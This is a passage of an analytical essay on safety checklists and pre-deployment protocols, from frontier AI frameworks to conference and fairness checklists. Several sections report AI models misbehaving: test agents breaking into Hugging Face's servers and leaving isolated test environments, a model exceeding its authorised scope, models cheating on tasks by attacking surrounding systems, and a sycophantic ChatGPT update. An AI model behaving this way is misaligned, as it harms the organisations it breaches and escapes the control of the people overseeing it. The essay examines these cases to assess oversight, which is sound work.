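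OpenAI can also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must announce the change and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must still be more protective than the other developer.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties dangerous capabilities to numbered AI Safety Levels. When the company released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied the Level 3 safeguards for the first time. The relevant threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

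In one small trial, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not determine whether the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. It therefore added filters that check prompts and answers for weapons information in real time, and strengthened its protections against theft of the model's trained parameters.

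Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day under the older Level 2 rules. It applied the same policy to both models but gave them different safeguards. If Anthropic had only wanted to look cautious, it could have put both under Level 3. But it had been developing the filters for months, so the evaluation probably determined which model got them and when, not whether Anthropic built them.

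### GPT-6 Astra

The first test of OpenAI's Critical threshold came in early August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had reached it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Information about those flaws in the training data may have inflated the score, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days in its attacks. In separate tests led by human experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it.

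OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also decided to restrict the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first and later extend them to people doing defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistakenly interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

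The evaluation was only one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing down. In July, agents running in an OpenAI test had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both that incident and the early evidence about Astra. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it delayed its largest planned training run for longer. It might have taken both steps because of the break-in even if Astra had scored poorly. The restrictions on Astra's cyber capabilities are easier to trace to the evaluation, because they apply to the abilities that the tests revealed.

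It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development. When it wrote the 2025 framework, it had not specified the safeguards a Critical model would need, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after finding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI still had not made the planned update. Some of Astra's training and testing continued under stricter controls, and the large training run resumed on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced its conclusion.

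A strict reader could say that the duty to halt began as soon as OpenAI could no longer rule out that the model was Critical. OpenAI could answer that the duty applies only once it has determined that a model is Critical, and that adequate safeguards were in place by then. *Path to Astra* says that the safeguards must cover both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by the model. It gives no passing threshold for either, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

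OpenAI's published results are encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters and monitoring would have to catch the other 8.5%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and planted opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of tests, which *Path to Astra* doesn't give. If a model cheats 3% of the time, the chance of seeing no cheating in 100 independent tests is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, so even a clean record would leave a rate of up to about 3% plausible.

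### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company held the model back and says it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

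If the report is right, this is the strongest of the three cases so far in which a test altered a company's plans. With Opus 4 and the first Astra, the developer added protections and went ahead with the release, but in this case the company gave up a planned launch of what was presumably a better product. It has since required a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

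### Doubts that didn't stop a release

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and agreeable. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that its formal evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

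None of the tests required for release had measured flattery. Testers had noticed a problem, but they had no score to weigh against the favourable ones. OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is an expert's impression rather than a measurement. Its Preparedness Framework would not have caught the problem, because flattery isn't one of the severe risks it tracks.

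Time pressure can weaken a check that a company carries out. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the tests, that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests to days. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months for that model. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

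Both accounts may be accurate. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so fewer days don't necessarily mean fewer tests. But some tests are hard to speed up. The GPT-4 tester said some dangerous capabilities became apparent only two months into testing. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published a few days after the article, gives frequent releases as a reason for relying on automated tests, backed by periodic deep dives.

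In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic methods of bringing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company said these lapses had posed minimal risk.

The three-day delay was probably harmless. Weak elicitation is a more serious fault because it makes a model look less capable than it is, so a dangerous model could pass the evaluation even if the evaluators followed every step of the protocol. Outsiders learned of the weak elicitation only because Anthropic chose to report it.

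### What did the rules require for GPT-5.3-Codex?

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users could use the model for everyday programming at launch, but that OpenAI delayed full access for software developers, who could have automated its use at scale, and reserved the riskiest cyber uses for vetted security professionals.

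The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI also lacked safeguards meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety work. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken its own framework and the California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the rule, although it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It said a model needs these safeguards only when it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

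The Midas Project's reading is closer to the wording of the framework's requirement, while OpenAI's fits the explanation of why the requirement exists. In the table of thresholds, the column of required safeguards includes protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) for any model that is High in cybersecurity, with no mention of autonomy. The condition about autonomy is in the neighbouring column, which explains the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, had already listed these safeguards as only "probably" required.

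The requirement also concerns "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use of the model by OpenAI itself. So even if the Midas Project read the rule correctly, the public release isn't enough to show whether OpenAI broke it. That depends on how the company was using the model internally and what protections it had there, which outsiders can't inspect.

After the Hugging Face break-in, some experts asked whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, Fortune (2026) reported in July. In November, California's attorney general sued the company. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies and kept testing models despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak to contain them. It also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during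 testing.

No court has yet ruled on these claims. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

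### The test itself can do harm

A pre-deployment protocol assumes that a model can do little damage before release. In July 2026, developers disclosed that models had reached real organisations from test environments that were supposed to be isolated. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, have revealed such cases.

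Good testing practice makes this danger worse, because testers switch off a model's refusals, give it powerful tools and may ask it to break into something. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but tests of a model's full ability omit many of those safeguards. Containment therefore has to be stronger for the test than for the finished product, and someone needs to check it before the test begins.

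OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the test environments. It also monitors tests as they run. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

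OpenAI has also proposed a requirement that would apply much earlier than release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that safety cases for AI may be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

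### Companies can rewrite the rules

A developer that finds its framework too demanding can change it. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before having to meet it. Anthropic met the narrower standard, which still led to new protections for Opus 4.

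A much larger change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic now dropped that unconditional promise and said it would consider a delay when it had a significant lead over its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was serious. It would not stop alone while others caught up or moved ahead.

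Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one careful company could leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone. The company also argued that the science of evaluation was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements without help from governments.

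Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise of regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals. It also separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, which tests frontier models, read an early draft. He told *Time* that he welcomed the emphasis on open reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold that triggers a pause provides such a moment, even if its exact position is somewhat arbitrary.

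Another objection is that if every company makes this kind of promise, none may have to pause. Suppose three companies are about equally advanced, and each will pause only if it has a clear lead. None of them will pause, even if all three believe that the next model is dangerous. Anthropic would reply that an unconditional promise by one company doesn't stop the other two. That is true, but Anthropic's unconditional promise also gave employees, customers and the public a definite standard for judging the company. The conditional version is harder to break because Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions apply.

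OpenAI's exception for when competitors are less careful rests on similar reasoning, but it lets OpenAI lower its safeguards even if the company hasn't lost its lead. OpenAI also narrowed its framework in 2025 by removing persuasion from the tracked risks, arguing that persuasion needs solutions across society and doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a broader response doesn't relieve OpenAI of its own responsibility.

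Other revisions have added checks. OpenAI added reviews during training, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, to parts of its framework in an April 2026 update. The number of revisions is therefore a poor measure of whether frameworks are getting weaker. Removing a pause matters more than adding several reports, because a report can't stop a release unless somebody acts on it.

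### Why these cases don't give a success rate

Nobody outside the companies can calculate how often a test changed a release decision, because the total number of decisions isn't public. Companies rarely announce that they abandoned a model early, or that a release went ahead after an argument in the advisory group.

Even a complete list of release decisions would not show how well the evaluations identified dangerous models. Suppose a company evaluates 20 models, holds back 2 and releases 18. If those 2 were the only dangerous models, the protocol caught them all, but if 8 of the released models were also dangerous, it missed most of them. It may never become clear which was true, because a dangerous model does no harm if nobody misuses it.

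The companies' motives are also hard to separate. OpenAI says that it restricted Astra for safety, and the test results support this. But the break-in had exposed the company to lawsuits, regulators and nervous customers, any of which could have given it a commercial reason for caution. Strict rules can also help a large developer compete. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that competitors may be less able than OpenAI to absorb the cost of such safeguards. However, OpenAI reports that its new controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a company would be unlikely to accept just for show.

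Outside evaluators could provide better evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four can see some of the internal material that OpenAI's researchers see, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outsiders the same access as employees.

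Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The first assessments focus on how models behave and whether safeguards work during training and internal use. They may show whether the evidence that reaches the Safety Advisory Group is sound, but the agreements don't require OpenAI to get the evaluators' approval before releasing a model.

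## Why do some checklists change practice while others become formalities?

A checklist might become a formality because nobody verifies the answers, bad answers have no consequences, the form comes too late to change the work, or complying takes too much effort. The table compares eight checklists on these points. The evidence in the last column varies widely in quality, from the randomised trial at *PLOS ONE* to companies' own accounts of their releases.

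| Checklist | Who answers | Who verifies | When | Cost of a bad answer | Effect found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PLOS ONE* animal-research form | Authors | Nobody compared it with the manuscript | Before peer review | None, even for authors who ignored the form | Small, with one of 38 parts clearly better |
| Nature journals' life-science form | Authors | Editors could, before acceptance | At revision | Possible trouble with the editor just before publication | Reporting improved compared with other journals |
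| NeurIPS paper checklist | Authors | Reviewers may, but nobody must | At submission | Rejection for leaving out the form, usually nothing for a "no" | Steep rise in hardware reporting, little sign of a general effect |
| Ethics and impact questions | Authors | Ethics reviewers, for flagged papers | At submission | Rejection in extreme cases | More disclosure of crowdworkers' pay, effect on research unknown |
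| ML Test Score | Engineers | Interviewers, in Google's own study | Before launch and afterwards | No fixed penalty | Some teams added tests, effect on failures unknown |
| Booking.com's assessment | Mostly software | The same software, using a central register | Monthly | A low score in a report to department heads | Scores rose, with no comparison group |
| Model card | Developers | Usually nobody | On release | Usually nothing | Many cards omit limitations, effect on use unknown |
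| Pre-deployment protocol | Company staff | An internal committee, sometimes outsiders | Before release | Delay, extra safeguards or, in California, a possible fine | Some releases delayed or restricted, frequency unknown |

Any two of these checklists differ in more than one way. The form at the Nature journals seems to have worked better than the one at *PLOS ONE*, but authors who filled it in also had more to lose and did so at a later stage. Such comparisons can show that an explanation is too simple, but not how much each factor matters.

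### Verification

Hardware reporting at NeurIPS accelerated more than anything else that Coakley and colleagues measured, even though nobody there has to verify the checklist answers. This suggests that checklists can sometimes work without verification. A reminder may be enough for an item like this, because authors know which processors they used, can report them in a sentence and usually have no reason to hide them.

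Reporting also clearly improved on two other items that required facts researchers already had: how animals were kept, in *PLOS ONE* papers, and what crowdworkers were paid, in NeurIPS papers. By contrast, few *PLOS ONE* papers reported a sample-size calculation even with the checklist, and a reminder doesn't help researchers who never did the calculation.

However, it is easy to decide that an item took little effort after seeing that it improved, and growth in hardware reporting sped up only slightly at AAAI and IJCAI, which also asked about it.

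Verification probably matters more when the true answer is one an author would rather not give, such as that an experiment was not run enough times. No machine learning conference appears to have tested this by adding verification to an existing checklist and changing nothing else.

### What a bad answer costs

Penalties change what people do, but not always in the intended way. At the Canadian hospital that Facey and colleagues observed, managers followed up on empty boxes, so nurses filled them in early. NeurIPS can reject a paper for leaving out the checklist, which gives authors a strong reason to complete it but not to answer carefully.

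A simple model shows how penalties and verification work together. Suppose an author has no error bars because each experiment ran only once. The author can do the extra runs, answer "no" and lower the chances of publication, or falsely answer "yes" and risk a penalty. The first option carries a loss of *c* and the second a loss of *p*. The third carries an average loss of *qF*, where *q* is the probability of getting caught and *F* is the penalty. An author who cares only about these losses will choose the option with the smallest one.

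The figures below are invented and measured in hours of work. The penalty for a false answer is always 60 hours.

| Policy | Do the extra runs | Answer "no" | Answer "yes" falsely | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of false answers caught, small cost for "no" | 20 | 5 | 3 | False "yes" |
| 5% caught, large cost for "no" | 20 | 40 | 3 | False "yes" |
| 50% caught, small cost for "no" | 20 | 5 | 30 | Honest "no" |
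| 50% caught, large cost for "no" | 20 | 40 | 30 | Extra runs |

Stricter penalties for "no" don't help here unless somebody also checks for false answers. Checks alone make the form more accurate but don't change the research. If complying takes only a minute, it is the authors' best option under all four policies, which would explain why reminders can work without checks or penalties. The model doesn't include honesty, which keeps many authors from answering falsely even when they could get away with it.

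Frontier developers have accepted much larger burdens than a few extra runs, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the company that bears the delay also judges the evidence, and its protocol can miss problems that the tests don't cover, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update.

### Timing

Most authors complete a conference checklist after their experiments are over. They can still add a missing detail to the paper, but they can't, for example, go back and randomly assign animals to groups. A checklist completed this late can therefore improve reporting much more easily than it can improve the study, although authors may remember the questions when they plan their next study.

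Earlier isn't always better for reporting, as the Nature journals' results at the revision stage suggest.

A checklist can change the work itself only if it reaches people while they can still act on it. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies and organised it by six project stages, from first idea to maintenance after launch. Most participants could name a point in each stage when their team already paused and could go through the items. Nobody has shown that a checklist used at these points works better than the same checklist used at the end of a project.

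### The work of complying

Tools can make a checklist item much easier to complete, as they did for carbon figures on model cards and canary releases at Google. People often leave a section blank when they have to think and write for themselves, as many did on Hugging Face's dataset cards.

The effort required doesn't explain everything, though. Preparing code for publication can take days, yet code sharing at NeurIPS was already rising quickly before the conference introduced its checklist. Researchers may have come to expect code from one another, and may have seen that shared code attracted readers. A checklist can look effective without having changed much if it covers a practice the community already values.

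### Decoupling

An organisation may also have reasons to keep a checklist that doesn't affect its work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them to. These structures bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they make the work more efficient. If the official rules conflict with the work, the organisation can separate the two, which is called decoupling. It then has less reason to inspect its work closely, because that might expose the gap.

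Suppose a company wants to sell an AI system to a bank that requires a fairness review. The company writes a review form and appoints someone to sign it, but the engineers keep the same deadlines and run the same tests. The bank receives the signed form and awards the company the contract. This can happen without anyone lying, particularly if the form's questions are vague.

Decoupling is a mismatch between the form and what people do, so a completed form alone can't establish it. Facey and colleagues found good evidence of it by watching operations and comparing what they saw with the ticked boxes. Conference papers with "yes" answers to every checklist question are more doubtful cases, since some of those checklists may have been accurate. An honest "no" isn't decoupling, because the form matches the work.

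### What practitioners report from inside companies

Research inside companies helps explain how the gap can arise. Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners, holding 14 interviews and two rounds of workshops that 38 of them attended. Participants said that a few committed people did fairness work when they happened to notice a problem. Those people worried that objecting would slow the product and hurt their careers. One said that without an official checkpoint, the only way to raise a concern was to be "this annoying squeaky wheel".

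The participants expected a formal checklist to help, but they also feared that teams would complete it superficially. One warned that any item based on meeting a certain number would be easy to game. Partly for this reason, the finished checklist sets no fairness thresholds. Instead, teams have to "scrutinize" the system for possible harms and define their own criteria. This makes the checklist harder to game, but outsiders also have more trouble telling whether a team did the work.

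The published version of Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist* warns teams that looking at each group separately can hide harms to people who belong to several. Teams have to work out for themselves which groups and harms matter for their product. A follow-up study by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, examined how practitioners adapt the checklist, because general-purpose resources can lack the detail a particular team needs.

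The 2020 study shows what practitioners wanted and expected, but it didn't test whether teams that used the checklist built fairer systems. The study recruited participants mainly through social media and personal contacts, so they were probably more interested in fairness than most people in the industry.

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at incentives. They interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, from 19 organisations. All had work that involved making AI systems fairer or more accountable. Eleven did this work as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. Some volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews.

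Most participants said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially bad publicity. Some therefore asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, an organisation set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

A checklist doesn't change these incentives if a manager still rewards only speed and revenue. At a workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings, attendees recommended, among other things, giving people at every level of an organisation the power to veto a project. That would let someone stop a project over a bad answer, but the study didn't compare any organisation before and after it introduced a veto. The interviews date from late 2019, before most of today's frontier safety frameworks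 existed.

### Do fairness toolkits encourage box-ticking?

Fairness toolkits are software packages that measure whether a model's results differ between groups, and some can also adjust the model to reduce the difference. They do more than a checklist can, but a team might still run the software, see an acceptable number and stop thinking about fairness. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested this concern in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* by interviewing 30 machine learning practitioners as they worked through a realistic task.

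Twenty participants already knew one of two popular toolkits. The other ten first planned a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. After a tutorial on one of the toolkits, they planned a second model to predict how heavily people would use medical services.

Before the tutorial, the ten participants did not naturally consider whether the model's predictions might be unfair. Afterwards, they discussed unfair results, compared ways of measuring them and weighed fairness against accuracy. But the researchers saw no change in how much they thought about other harms, or about whether anyone should build the system.

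| Experience with fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None before the study | 10 | 6 |
| Some | 9 | 4 |
| Extensive | 11 | 2 |

People who took a toolkit at face value applied every available measure without asking whether it suited the task, or accepted a model once an arbitrary score looked good. So a toolkit can make beginners notice a problem but also lead them to oversimplify it. The lower figure for experienced users suggests training might help, although naturally critical people may also be more likely to seek that experience.

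The before-and-after result can't separate the effect of the toolkit from the effect of the interview. All ten newcomers did the tasks in the same order, and the interviewers asked them about harms along the way. One participant said the whole discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. The researchers would have needed another group that answered the same questions without the toolkit tutorial.

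Participants also pointed out that noticing a harm didn't give them the power to act on it. They could raise a problem, but the people who had requested the model usually decided whether to use it.

### In defence of imperfect checklists

A checklist might be worth keeping even if many people complete it carelessly. Newcomers can learn from it what colleagues expect, junior staff can cite it when they object, and others can examine the record it leaves. The evidence is stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

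Madaio and colleagues' participants believed that official processes get time and money that good intentions don't. One recalled that teams once released products despite accessibility problems but now hold such products back. This is one person's recollection, and managers may have had more to do with the change than the accessibility checklist did. Hardware reporting at NeurIPS has also grown, which fits the claim about expectations, but the cause of that growth is uncertain.

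The evidence that checklists help junior staff raise objections comes mainly from medicine. Madaio and colleagues cite research in which nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns, and surgeons were more likely to listen, after hospitals introduced surgical checklists. Machine learning practitioners hoped for the same effect, but their hopes don't show that checklists have it in their field.

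It is much clearer that checklists leave useful records. Jinnath and Zhao could find contradictory answers because EMNLP had published its forms. The Midas Project based its complaint against OpenAI on the wording of the company's own framework. In both cases, outsiders could compare statements even though they could not see the underlying work.

A completed checklist is useful as a record only if someone examines it. It can also mislead readers into trusting a paper or model more than they otherwise would. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with machine learning checklists, so it is hard to say whether carelessly completed ones do more good than harm.

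### What the proposed remedies would catch

Proposals to improve conference checklists include required justifications, review of the code, automated checks of the text, and experiment records signed by an outside service, each of which catches different faults.

| Fault | Justifications | Code review | Automated text check | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper leaves out a detail | Often, if a reviewer reads them | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes |
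| The code is missing or doesn't run | Missing code only | Yes | Missing links only | Partly, as it shows what ran for the author |
| The author changed a result after the run | No | Only if someone reruns the code and compares | No | Yes, if someone compares the record with the paper |
| The author reported the best of many runs | No | Rarely | No | Only if all the runs were recorded |
| Test data leaked into the training data | Rarely | If a reviewer spots it in the code | Rarely | No |

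Compulsory justifications take authors some time on each answer and require almost nothing of organisers. Authors can use them to point reviewers to the evidence, but can also satisfy the rule with filler like ICML's stock statement.

**Artifact review** takes much more work, because volunteers have to inspect and run the authors' code, data and other materials. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body that runs many computer science conferences, awards badges to papers that pass. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) points out that this review is optional and usually takes place after acceptance, too late to affect which papers get in. The badges for functional and reusable code certify that the code is documented, complete and able to run, but not that it produced the numbers in the paper.

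Keita and Homan also summarise a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine learning papers at four leading security conferences. Only 40% of the papers came with materials such as code, and 44% of those materials ran successfully, so about 18% of all the papers had materials that worked. Introducing review committees at the conferences did not lead to a statistically significant improvement in either availability or function. The study could have missed a modest improvement, but the result gives little reason to expect a large one from an optional badge.

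Automated checks are easy enough to run on every submission. The simplest could flag contradictory answers, like those in the EMNLP forms, for authors to resolve before they submit. A language model can also look for missing information, but at the error rates that Coakley and colleagues measured for Gemini, it would make about 440 mistakes on hardware and 3,500 on the experimental setup at a conference the size of NeurIPS 2024. Reviewers could use the results to decide where to look, but organisers shouldn't reject papers on that basis alone. A program also can't determine from the text whether an author made up the error bars.

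### Experimental records that authors can't disown

To address invented or altered results, Keita and Homan propose that conferences eventually require "nonrepudiable" records, a term from computer security for records that the person responsible can't later alter or deny. They have built a tool called K-Veritas to produce them.

A researcher starts an experiment with one extra command, and the tool monitors the program without changing it. It records the printed output, the code files and the computer's workload, then reduces this record to a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if any part of the record changed. The tool sends only the hash to an outside service, which signs it with a secret key the researcher never has. Anyone can later check the signature, and the training data never leave the researcher's machine.

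If *R* is the true record, the chance that an altered record *R\** passes with some signature *σ\** is

Pr[Verify(*R\**, *σ\**) = 1 and *R\** ≠ *R*] ≤ *ε*<sub>sig</sub> + *ε*<sub>hash</sub>.

The two terms on the right are the probabilities of forging the signature and of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero with the methods the tool uses, so an author can't change 91.2% to 94.2% in the record without detection. If the author changed only the paper, a reader who compared it with the record would notice.

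The formula covers changes to the record, but not dishonesty in the experiment. A program that only prints "94.2%" would get a valid signature. K-Veritas checks for hardware activity that matches the claimed work, but this check can fail for short runs. One record in the tool's public registry covers an evaluation that lasted 1.8 seconds and used no measurable processor time. Its report correctly states that there was too little information to judge whether the activity was genuine.

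The service also can't fully prevent selective reporting. It counts every run that the tool observes, including failed ones, but not runs made without the tool. Suppose a method's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. An author could try 20 random starting points in private and repeat only the best one under observation. On average, that run would score about 0.9 points above the method's true mean, and the signed record would accurately show a single run. Keita and Homan acknowledge this gap and note that someone who controls the computer's operating system could also feed the tool false information.

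Keita and Homan compare the extra work for authors to adding logging software. Conferences would need to pay for storage, security and audits. They would also depend on an outside service, and anyone who stole its key could sign anything. Keita and Homan suggest making the records voluntary at first and compulsory within three to eight years. They are promoting their own tool, and its registry held only 43 records when they revised the proposal. Nobody has tested whether the tool changes what researchers report.

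Deliberate fabrication may also be a small part of the problem. Keita and Homan cite a review of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, while up to 34% admitted to other questionable practices. People probably under-report both. Keita and Homan also cite a survey that found 294 papers across 17 fields with data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training and inflates its score. A leaky experiment would produce a valid signed record, so someone would still have to read the code to find the mistake.
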